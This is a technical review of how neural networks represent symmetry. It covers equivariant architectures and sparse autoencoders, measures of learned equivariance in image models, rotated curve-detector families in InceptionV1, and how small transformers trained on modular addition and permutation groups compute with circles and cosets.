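In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman (2026) add that a layer's constant offset can be nonzero only in the invariant part. Adding flips to the group also removes b, because a rotation of the plane by an arbitrary angle doesn't commute with a flip. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) use this sparsity to speed up vision transformers, now the dominant image networks, which process a picture as a set of patches. Under D4, the transformers' linear layers have an eighth of the usual weights and need 5.33 times fewer arithmetic operations.

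### Which nonlinearities and sparsity rules respect a group

An SAE also needs a nonlinear step, and the usual choices preserve equivariance if the group only permutes the latents. For the ReLU, this follows from Cohen and Welling's result on functions applied to each activation separately. The L1 penalty is unchanged because it sums the same numbers in a different order. TopK keeps the same values in their new positions unless there is a tie. For example, a plus sign gives four edge detectors equal outputs, so TopK with k = 2 must choose two of them arbitrarily, even though the image is symmetric between all four.

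These rules can fail if the group mixes the latents. In the earlier example, the coordinates in the edge detectors' rotating plane were (2.5, −0.5), and a quarter turn changed them to (0.5, 2.5). Applying a ReLU before the turn gives (0, 2.5), but applying it after the turn gives (0.5, 2.5). Ông and Bökman prove that if a group's matrices commute with every function applied coordinate by coordinate, they must all be permutation matrices.

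Some sparsity rules are unaffected by sign changes as well as permutations. A quarter turn of a plane only swaps the two axes and reverses a sign, so the sum of absolute values stays the same. A 45-degree turn takes (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum from 1 to about 1.41. An L1 penalty would therefore be larger for the same feature at some orientations than at others. TopK with k = 1 would keep all of (1, 0) but only half the squared length of the rotated vector.

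One remedy is to give each latent a full set of copies that the group permutes. Under C4, a latent needs four copies, or two if a half turn leaves its pattern unchanged. A network that works in irreducible coordinates can switch to these copies, apply the nonlinearity and switch back, as the transformers of Nordström and colleagues do.

The other remedy is to treat each block of coordinates as a unit and gate it by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Suppose the gate shortens every block by 1 and removes blocks shorter than that. The pair (2.5, −0.5) has length 2.55 and becomes about (1.52, −0.30). Its copy rotated by 90°, (0.5, 2.5), becomes about (0.30, 1.52), as equivariance requires. An L1 penalty or TopK can also use block lengths. However, a gated block can't respond to one orientation and ignore the others, since the gate depends only on length.

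### Dictionaries made from copies

Researchers used copies in *sparse coding*, a forerunner of the SAE, long before anyone applied SAEs to large networks. Sparse coding has a dictionary but no separate encoder, so an algorithm searches for the code for each image that minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. When trained on photographs, it learns a dictionary of mostly edge detectors, repeated at many positions, sizes and angles.

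Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, replaced this dictionary with 500 to 4,000 moved, rotated and stretched copies of a single filter. Training adjusted only the filter's shape. On 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the filter became a Gabor filter, a striped patch that fades towards its borders and detects edges at one angle.

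Bergstra and his co-authors tested the single filter by rebuilding new images from only the K largest coefficients and measuring the error. It needed about half as many coefficients as an ordinary dictionary for the same error, and 100 images were enough to learn it. But the ordinary dictionaries had too little training data, and many entries in the larger ones were copies of training images. The single filter's codes were also not exactly equivariant. The researchers drew the positions, angles and sizes at random, so rotating one dictionary entry doesn't generally produce another. *Transformational Sparse Coding* (2017) learned the features jointly with their transformations and performed comparably to ordinary sparse coding.

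Exact equivariance requires complete orbits. Cohen and Welling achieved this in 2016 with *group convolutions*, which compute one output for each member g of the group:

output(g) = Σₕ w(h⁻¹g) · input(h)

The weight depends only on the transformation that takes h to g, so transforming the input permutes the outputs. For C4 alone, this is the matrix with four shifted weights found above. *Equivariant Priors for Compressed Sensing with Unknown Orientation* (2022) describes a group convolutional network as alternating such layers with coordinatewise nonlinearities.

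Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, brought rotated filters into *unfolded* networks, in which each layer performs one step of a sparse coding algorithm:

z ← S(z + αWᵀ(x − Wz))

The step compares the input x with the current reconstruction Wz and changes the code z to reduce the difference. S then moves every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. All the networks had four layers of 60 filters, but the equivariant ones learned only some of their filters and made the rest by rotating those. The table shows how accurately each network classified images.

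| Network | Learned filters per layer | Parameters | Rotated digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 56,290 | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| Rotations by 90° | 15 | 21,730 | 86.6% | 72.2% |
| Rotations by 60° | 10 | 17,890 | 80.1% | 73.1% |

The main gain is in size. Accuracy differs little apart from one clear loss, which may come from the interpolation needed to rotate a filter by 60 degrees. Theodosis and Ba also trained three versions with picture-sized filters on upright digits, and all three scored about 37% on rotated ones. Equivariance alone probably wouldn't help much here, because rotating a digit permutes its code, and a classifier trained only on upright digits hasn't been trained to recognise the permuted code.

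### Inference that follows the image

An equivariant dictionary doesn't guarantee equivariant codes. When a dictionary has more entries than the image has dimensions, several codes may be equally good, and a search could return unrelated ones for an image and its rotated copy. *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen, 2023) proved that one search method avoids this problem.

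In this model, every dictionary entry is a transformed copy of one template, and each entry has its own model neuron. A neuron receives more input the better its entry matches the image, and it inhibits neurons with overlapping entries. All neurons start at zero and change until their activity settles. If we transform the image and relabel the neurons to match, the relabelled activity also starts at zero and obeys the equations for the transformed image. Those equations have only one solution that starts at zero, so the transformed image produces exactly the relabelled activity.

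Shewmake and colleagues also proved that when a scene is rebuilt from its code, changing one object's coefficients moves only that object. Their proof for the search that finds the code covers only transformations of the whole image, so it doesn't establish that the search finds the right new code when only one object moves.

Their experiment was a demonstration, with no numerical score. They built the dictionary by hand from shifted Gabor filters and two larger templates, generated scenes from it, and showed that the inferred codes were sparse and moved with the objects. The dictionary was therefore correct from the start, and the only transformations were translations. Later that year, *Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Buracas and colleagues, 2023) added independent rotations of several objects, again in simple scenes.

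### The Lorentz-group autoencoder

Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce *jets*, narrow sprays of particles. Physicists describe each particle by a four-vector containing its energy and the three components of its momentum. The Lorentz group contains rotations and *boosts*, which convert these numbers to what an observer moving at a different velocity would measure. Boosts change a particle's energy and momentum but not its mass, whose square (in suitable units) is the energy squared minus the momentum squared.

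Hao, Kansal and colleagues (2022), in *Lorentz group equivariant autoencoders*, built an autoencoder for jets of up to 30 particles that respects Lorentz symmetry. In line with Schur's lemma, its linear layers combine invariant numbers only with each other and four-vectors only with each other. The network gets its nonlinearity by multiplying features and splitting the products into irreducible parts. It also gates the messages passed between particles, using the invariant size of the difference between their four-vectors. The code for a jet is one invariant number and a few four-vectors, all with complex entries.

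The Lorentz-equivariant autoencoder was trained on simulated jets from light quarks and gluons and compared with a graph network and a convolutional network. At similar code sizes, the interquartile range of the relative error in jet mass was 0.003 for the best Lorentz version and 0.042 for the convolutional network. But the best Lorentz version depended on the order in which the particles were listed. A second Lorentz version, which ignored the order, had an interquartile range of 0.134.

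A second test used the reconstruction error to detect jets from top quarks and W and Z bosons, which were absent from the training data. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary jets, one Lorentz model detected 62% of these new jets, compared with 44% for the graph network and 25% for the convolutional network. Averaged over all thresholds, the graph network did slightly better (0.82 against 0.80). The Lorentz models also reconstructed jet masses just as accurately when trained on 1% of the data, while the convolutional network's accuracy declined steadily and then dropped sharply as the training set shrank.

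The code was partly interpretable. In a model with two latent four-vectors, the imaginary part of their sum tracked the jet's momentum. How a latent transforms limits what it can encode but doesn't fully determine it. A latent four-vector can also carry invariant information, because its Lorentz length is invariant, so Hao and colleagues go too far when they argue that invariant quantities such as mass must be in the invariant latents. In their own results, the lengths of the latent four-vectors differed between ordinary jets and the other kinds.

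### An invariant code plus a group element

The invariant linear autoencoder lost the orientation of its input. Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations*, store the orientation separately. Their encoder computes an invariant code z, and the decoder turns z into one member of the orbit, the *canonical input*. Another network predicts the group element ψ(x) that carries the canonical input to the actual one:

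x ≈ ψ(x) · decoder(z)

All the parts train together to minimize the reconstruction error. The canonical orientation emerges during training without anyone choosing it, and it can change if training starts again from different random weights.

When the input rotates by g, the predicted rotation must also change by g, up to the input's stabiliser (the rotations that leave the input unchanged). For a straight line, two predictions that differ by a half turn are equally correct. To predict a rotation in the plane, an equivariant network outputs a vector whose angle gives the rotation. In three dimensions one vector isn't enough, because rotating it about its own axis leaves it unchanged, so Winter and colleagues use two.

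The invariant autoencoder was trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. For quarter turns the code stayed the same up to rounding errors, and at other angles it varied slightly because of interpolation. Another experiment used lists of 20 to 100 digits, with the permutations of the list as the group. An ordinary autoencoder needed at least as many code dimensions as digits to reconstruct a list perfectly. The invariant model needed far fewer, and the number didn't grow with the length of the list.

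On small molecules, the autoencoder with invariant codes rebuilt atom positions with a typical error of 0.15 ångströms, about a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. On three-dimensional shapes rotated at random by multiples of 90 degrees, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 labelled examples was 81% accurate with the invariant codes and 63% accurate with the codes of an ordinary autoencoder.

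The design stores one group element for the whole input. This suits a single digit or molecule, but two objects that turn independently would need one element each.

### Symmetry tests for explanations

An exactly invariant classifier gives a picture and its transformed copy the same probability of, for example, showing a T-shirt. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation of such a classifier must respect the symmetry too. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that mattered, should transform in the same way as the input. Lists of the most influential training examples or of the concepts present should stay the same.

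They score an explanation e by averaging over the group:

score = average over g of similarity(e(gx), ρ(g)e(x))

Here ρ(g) is the expected change in the explanation, or the identity if the explanation should stay the same. A perfect score is 1. Gradient SHAP, a common method for making saliency maps, fails visibly on one of the paper's clothing pictures. The classifier gives the same output for the picture and its transformed copy, but the map changes. Averaging over the group can fix explanations that should be invariant but aren't.

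A useless explanation can score highly because the score measures only consistency. For example, a saliency map that marks every pixel equally scores 1. The rule that concepts should stay the same does not always suit SAE latents. When an image rotates, a latent for "a curve that opens upwards" should switch off and a latent for the new direction should switch on. The equivariance score, with a permutation of the latents as the expected change, fits this case better than the invariance score.

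### Exact constraints and ordinary networks

In 2026, exact equivariance is common in some scientific models. *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-Promoting Fine-Tuning* (Cho, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models for energies and forces in materials often use equivariant graph networks. Standard image models still have no built-in symmetry under rotations or flips, although adding it now takes less computation than it used to. On ImageNet, a transformer by Nordström and colleagues with D4-equivariant layers in its first half scored 85.0%, while the ordinary version scored 84.6%. The equivariant version used 61% as much computation. A fully invariant version scored 84.7% and lost no accuracy on rotated images, while the other two lost about 13 percentage points. Ông and Bökman trained much smaller transformers on aerial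 photographs. The equivariant ones were clearly better than the ordinary one when trained on 10% of the data, but practically the same when trained on all of it.

The Lorentz autoencoder performed well even though detector effects make its symmetry only approximate in real data. Exact constraints are a bigger problem for an SAE trained on an ordinary network's activations, because they require a fixed matrix to map each feature's direction exactly to the direction of the rotated feature. If the network's actual direction differs from the matrix's output by 10 degrees, the dictionary entry misses 3% of the feature's squared strength, and at 30 degrees it misses 25%. Other latents must then represent the missing part, or it remains as error. AlexNet's imperfect maps suggest that such mismatches are common, particularly in deeper layers. The SAEs in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*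 therefore adapt to how equivariant the network is.

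## How much symmetry trained networks learn by themselves, 2020 to 2026

An SAE can adapt to a network's symmetry only if the network has some. Since 2020, researchers have traced the near-equivariance of layers such as AlexNet's early ones to individual neurons, and have measured learned equivariance in hundreds of newer networks.

### Families of rotated neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, are transformed copies of one another. A neuron here means a whole channel. The best-known family consists of ten curve detectors, each of which responds most strongly to curves facing one particular direction.

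To check that the ten detectors respond to the same pattern at different angles, the researchers took images that strongly activate one detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded the responses of all ten. As the curve turns away from the first detector's preferred angle, that detector's response fades and its neighbour's grows, and this repeats from one detector to the next around the circle.

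Stabilisers explain why some families are shorter than others. The line detectors repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees, and the detectors for hatched textures after 90. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating such a detector by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, and moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel swaps them back, so the stabiliser contains the combination of these changes but neither change alone.

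If the ten detectors are evenly spaced, they are 36 degrees apart, so a quarter turn in C4 moves a curve by two and a half places, and no permutation of the ten neurons can describe the change. A transformation matrix M that mixes the neurons still can if each detector responds to a broad enough range of angles. The response at an in-between angle is then a weighted sum of the ten responses, just as enough samples determine a smooth wave.

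In the middle layers, rotated families become less common and mirror pairs take their place. For example, one neuron responds to dog snouts that point left and another to snouts that point right. This fits the training photographs, in which edges occur at every angle but upside-down dogs are rare. In other families, the neurons detect the same feature at different sizes or in different hues. Olah and colleagues also include neurons for short-snouted and long-snouted dogs, though no simple transformation of an image turns one kind of dog into the other.

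### How the weights rotate

The copies would be a curiosity if the network computed each of them in its own way. Olah and colleagues found instead that the weights between families approximately follow the rule

W(a → b) = W(Ta → Tb)

where a is a neuron in one layer, b is a neuron in a later layer, and T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. Group convolutions impose this rule exactly.

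In the simplest circuits, neurons that respond equally at any orientation feed neurons that respond to a particular one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in InceptionV1 that respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. Their main inputs fall into two groups, one for fine detail and one for coarse patterns, both at any angle. A detector for fine texture on the left has positive weights from the fine-detail group on its left side and negative ones on its right, and the reverse for the coarse group. Detectors for other angles have the same arrangement of weights, rotated to match. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 have similar detectors, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

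Other circuits do the reverse and build an invariant neuron from rotated ones. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to a green centre surrounded by purple, a pattern that looks the same at every angle. It takes input from colour contrast detectors, using the one for green on the left and purple on the right to the right of the centre, and the one for green below and purple above in the area above the centre. Rotating the image changes which detector fires at each place, but their total input to the neuron stays the same. Olah and colleagues note that these weights have the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

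When both layers contain rotated families, what matters is the angle between the two neurons. Olah and colleagues picked four curve detectors a quarter turn apart in each of two layers, choosing ones with especially clean weights. Each later detector has positive weights from the earlier detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one facing the opposite way. If we ignore positions and the remaining connections and set the weights to 1 and −1, the circuit is

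```
        1  0 −1  0
W   =   0  1  0 −1
       −1  0  1  0
        0 −1  0  1
```

Each row of W is the row above shifted by one place, as equivariance to C4 requires. W multiplies the invariant and sign-changing parts by 0 and the rotating plane by 2, so it keeps the direction a curve faces and discards the total amount of curve. This helps because the earlier detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the wrong way. W turns outputs of (5, 0, 1, 0) into (4, 0, −4, 0), and a ReLU then leaves (4, 0, 0, 0). The later detectors in InceptionV1 lack the weak response. In the real network, the small spatial filter that connects each pair of neurons also rotates.

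In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this understanding by setting a network's weights by hand. Its curve neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

### Missing members and forced copies

The feature families that networks learn by themselves often lack some members. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors leave two wide gaps in the range of angles. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill these gaps. A network may still represent a feature that has no neuron of its own by spreading it over several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors in some of the gaps. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which someone who studies only one member would miss.

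Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which every feature in one half of the neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half was rotation-invariant. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Its rotating half still learned counterparts of several naturally occurring families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The design forced the rotated copies, so only the match in patterns is informative. They regard that match as a successful prediction, though they judged it by eye.

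### The Lie derivative

Finding families by hand is slow, and it can't show whether one network is more equivariant than another. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed a score based on very small transformations. Let gₜ be a shift or rotation by an amount t, and let ρ(gₜ) be the change that an equivariant function f should show in its output. The *Lie derivative* of f is

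Lf(x) = d/dt [ ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx) ] at t = 0

Lf(x) measures how fast the output departs from f(x) when we move the image slightly, apply f, and then undo the expected change in the output. The *local equivariance error* is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. If Lf(x) is zero for every image and every basic direction of movement, f is equivariant to all transformations that small steps can reach, which include shifts and rotations but not flips.

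The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so it can be split by layer. If a layer h feeds a layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · Lh(x)

where J is the matrix of f's rates of change at h(x). The first term is the error that f adds, and the second is the error from h after f has amplified or reduced it. A deep network has one such term for each layer.

Much of the error came from *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the grid shows up as a coarser one. For example, if a row of 16 activations contains a wave with 6 cycles, a ReLU adds higher frequencies, including a wave with 12 cycles. But 16 samples can't represent a wave with more than 8 cycles, so the 12-cycle wave shows up as a false wave with 4 cycles. When the image shifts slightly to the right, the false wave moves three times as far to the left. After a shift of exactly one pixel, the error vanishes, because the false wave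 repeats every four pixels and moving it three pixels left is the same as moving it one pixel right. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts therefore don't detect aliasing.

In the convolutional networks, most of the error came from nonlinearities and from layers that shrink the grid. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which converts the image into patches. ResNet-50's layers contributed nearly the same shares of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests a common cause.

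Gruver and colleagues then measured the equivariance error of 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models had lower error, and vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, even though convolution was designed for shifts. Among models of equal accuracy, the two types didn't differ significantly. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than Blur-Pool, an anti-aliasing filter for convolutional networks. All types were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar medical images such as tissue slides.

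A general-purpose transformer could also learn rotation well when the task required it. After further training on handwritten digits at all angles, its error rate was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's group convolutional network and 0.68% for Weiler and Cesa's later design.

The comparison of the 410 models used their final predictions, which should not change when the image moves, so it measures invariance at the output and reveals little about hidden activations. Confidence may also explain part of the link between equivariance and accuracy. A small change in a network's raw score for a class moves a probability of 0.6 about 24 times as much as a probability of 0.99, so a confident model can look more equivariant. Two other measures gave similar trends, but they also used the models' predictions.

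Applying the Lie derivative to hidden layers requires a guess about ρ. Gruver and colleagues assume that a transformation moves hidden activations across the grid but leaves the channels fixed, but in the curve detectors, a rotation also moves activity between channels. A wrong guess assigns an error to one layer and an equal and opposite error to the next, so it changes the split by layer but not the total error, which depends only on the image and the final output. Schlesinger and colleagues tested the local equivariance error on networks that are exactly equivariant by design and in which rotations mix channels. It failed to identify any of them as equivariant.

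### Matching channels

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, automated the search for rotated copies. They take a channel c's output for the transformed image and look for the channel c′ whose output for the original image, once transformed on the grid, matches it best:

score(c, g) = maximum over c′ of corr( ψ_c(gx), g·ψ_c′(x) )

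A layer's score is the average over its channels. An invariance score compares each channel only with itself.

They use correlation because the more common cosine similarity depends on the average level of the activations. For example, the outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are opposites, with a correlation of −1 and a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every number leaves the correlation at −1 but raises the cosine similarity to 0.995. A layer could therefore seem equivariant only because its average activation is large.

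Several things changed the scores:

- Training on randomly cropped images raised equivariance to shifts in the middle and late layers of a ResNet-44, as did RandAugment, a method that applies a random mix of changes to each training image. Horizontal flips had no significant effect.
- Narrower networks had higher scores in their hidden layers than networks with up to eight times as many channels. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network has to encode images more efficiently.
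- Rotating the training digits by multiples of 90 degrees made no clear difference to a small network until its last layers, whether or not the network had to report the rotation. Even with upright digits, its early and middle layers were much more equivariant than invariant, so they had learned rotated copies rather than symmetrical filters.

The finding about width is strengthened by the fact that wide networks scored lower even though a wide layer has more candidates for c′, which should raise its score by giving more chances of an accidental match.

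Bruintjes and colleagues also compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, another network that works on patches. The convolutional networks had higher scores in the early and middle layers for both shifts and quarter turns. This seems to conflict with the results of Gruver and colleagues, who measured the effect of tiny shifts on final predictions rather than the effect of whole-pixel shifts on hidden layers. In Bruintjes and colleagues' own results, the vision transformer had low rotation scores in the hidden layers but the highest of all six models after the final averaging over positions. A network can apparently produce an invariant output without equivariant hidden layers of this kind.

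The matching score depends on individual channels. If a layer encodes each feature as a combination of many channels, its activations may transform by an exact matrix M even if no channel has a good partner. The score also doesn't test whether the matches form a group, since several channels can share one partner. The score works only for transformations that map the grid onto itself, which limits rotations to quarter turns.

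### Comparing whole layers

Measuring invariance alone avoids these limits because it requires no map between activations. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) measured how much each activation varies as the image transforms. The pattern of invariance inside their convolutional networks hardly changed when they retrained the networks from different random weights, but it did change with the dataset and the transformation.

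Schlesinger and colleagues measure equivariance without specifying a map. Let K contain the dot products between the activation vectors of every pair of images, after subtracting the mean vector, and let K′ contain the same for the transformed images. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is the similarity of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

If M only rotates or reflects the activation space, it preserves all dot products, so K′ equals K and CKA is 1. If M stretches some directions, CKA can fall below 1 even though the layer is exactly equivariant. In the earlier example with squared outputs, where the fitted linear maps left large errors, CKA clearly separated the equivariant filter (0.74) from Sobel-X (0.007). A high CKA also doesn't show which rule the activations follow.

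By this measure, augmenting the training data with transformed images usually increased equivariance across the architectures and tasks that Schlesinger and colleagues tested. Bruintjes and colleagues found no such effect in the early and middle layers in their digit experiment. The results may differ because training on rotated images organises whole layers without producing neat pairs of channels.

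*SEIS* (2026) compares subspaces of activations and scores equivariance and invariance separately. It reports that convolutional networks move from equivariance to invariance with depth, and that augmentation strengthens both. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that its equivariance score drops for networks in which rotations mix channels.

### Scale in ResNet18

Olah and colleagues found large and small versions of the same feature, usually in different layers. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) asked whether a network combines them. Each ResNet block adds its input to the result it computes, channel by channel. If a channel of the input detects a small pattern and the same channel of the computed result detects a larger version, their sum responds to both sizes.

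Longon generated synthetic images that strongly excite each channel and applied two criteria. Enlarging the image made for the input channel had to increase the computed channel's response, and the sum's responses to the two channels' images had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In each of two blocks, 18% of the channels met both criteria (23 channels in one and 46 in the other). Only two other blocks had any channels that did, six in one and two in the other.

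Longon then replaced the activations of the passing channels with their averages and measured accuracy on photographs enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height and resizing what remained. He did the same with random channels whose removal did about as much damage or more at normal size. Removing the scale-invariant channels did relatively more damage on enlarged photographs than at normal size. The effect was consistent but small, and he calls the findings tentative. His criteria rely entirely on synthetic images, so a channel that passes might behave differently on natural photographs.

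### Orientation in vision transformers

Most of the evidence on individual features comes from convolutional networks, in which each early neuron responds to only a small area of the image. Transformers can mix information from the whole image in their first layer. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers still develop a code for orientation like that of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision in mammals. The team showed trained transformers 720 striped patterns, combining 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions, and recorded the activations at nine depths.

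The main score is the correlation, over all pairs of patterns, between the difference in activations and the difference in orientation. In most models, it rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. It stayed high to about 60% of the depth in DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, but collapsed after 10% in AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. Models of different sizes in the same family had nearly identical curves of score against depth, except in AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but not deeper.

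Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most, but the models also differed in their training data. A comparison of three models trained to match images with text covers only part of that difference.

They also trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer and found that the early layers had the most latents that respond selectively to orientation. In a model with public training snapshots, the number of orientation-selective neurons grew during training in the early and middle layers and shrank in the deep ones.

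A layer can have a low correlation score without being invariant, because it can still encode orientation after orientation stops dominating the differences between its activations. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict cos 2θ and sin 2θ, where θ is the orientation of the stripes. Its R-squared exceeded 0.95 in every layer of every model, including layers where the correlation had already fallen.

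The probe result bears more directly on M. It means that each layer contains two directions along which the activations trace a circle as the stripes rotate, turning twice as fast as the stripes. A quarter turn of the stripes flips the sign of both coordinates, so under C4 they belong to the sign-changing part. But M has to predict all of the activations, for photographs as well as stripes.

### Monkey visual cortex

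Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, tested for linear equivariance in a monkey's brain. They recorded 29 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, while the monkey viewed 20 objects from 50 directions each. For each object, they searched for a projection of the neural responses to three dimensions in which the known 3D rotation between two views would turn one response into the other. The best projections did better than chance, but only about as well as those for a late layer of AlexNet and worse than those for its earlier layers or the raw pixels. The evidence for equivariance was therefore weak. Each object also had its own projection, so even a close fit would not have shown that one map works for all objects.

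## Circular features and networks trained on group arithmetic, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have to estimate how rotating an image changes a network's activations. When a network does arithmetic on a small set of symbols, they can instead run every possible input and record the change. The simplest case is addition modulo p, in which the numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1, like hours on a clock. Adding 1 repeatedly visits all p numbers and returns to the start, so the numbers form a group like C4, but with p members.

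### Addition on a circle

Take p = 12 and place each number a on a circle at an angle of 30a degrees, with coordinates (cos 30a°, sin 30a°). Adding 1 to a then multiplies the coordinates by a fixed matrix:

```
M   =   cos 30°  −sin 30°
        sin 30°   cos 30°
```

M¹² is the identity, just as adding 1 twelve times changes nothing.

A network can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees and the coordinates are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The trigonometric identities

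cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

give (0.5, 0.87). This is the point at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. To choose it, the network can score every candidate by the cosine of the angle between this point and the candidate's own point. The score is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for 8, but it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer.

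A second circle widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at 30ka degrees. When k = 5, the candidates 1 and 3 are 150 degrees away from 2 and score −0.87. The two circles' scores then add up to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. Some frequencies place different numbers at the same point. When k = 2, adding 6 makes a full turn, so adding 6 belongs to the stabiliser of every point, and the 12 numbers share six points. If the modulus is a prime p, every circle keeps all p numbers apart.

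In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

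Nanda and colleagues split the network's weights into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the layer that turns numbers into vectors, and the later layers mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding 1 to an input rotates each frequency's plane by a fixed angle, from about 45 degrees for frequency 14 to 166 degrees for frequency 52. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

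The circles formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the answers the network had memorised.

### Irreducible representations or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the method from circles to any finite group. They trained networks to predict the product ab of two group elements. In their account, a network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irreducible representation and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so c = ab scores highest. A rotation of a plane by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so for modular addition this score reduces to the cosine score.

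Their main example was S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In a network with 128 neurons, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One has a single dimension and records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, has four dimensions. Seven neurons were used for the first, 119 were used for the second, and two never fired. Deleting the standard representation of the product from the neurons' outputs made the network perform worse than random guessing.

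The account also fitted networks trained on six other groups. But networks that started from different random weights often learned different irreducible representations, even for the same group.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects, and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input to almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup.

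In one of their examples, the first rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the object in place i to place 1. Together they move the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. A neuron receives 2j − 6 from the first rearrangement and 6 − 2i from the second, so its total input is 2(j − i). After the ReLU, it fires only when j is larger than i. A partner neuron with the opposite signs fires only when i is larger. If neither fires, i = j, so the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify any rearrangement of five objects.

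This procedure needs no matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues found no sign of it except for the one-dimensional representation. They also argued that neurons built on cosets would produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had seen. In one test, they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what a neuron and its partner compute together. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

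Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. The standard representation of S5 permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from one rearrangement measures how far along a fixed direction that rearrangement places one of these vectors. This input is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ, so it involves only one irreducible representation. It is also the same for all rearrangements that send the vector to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset.

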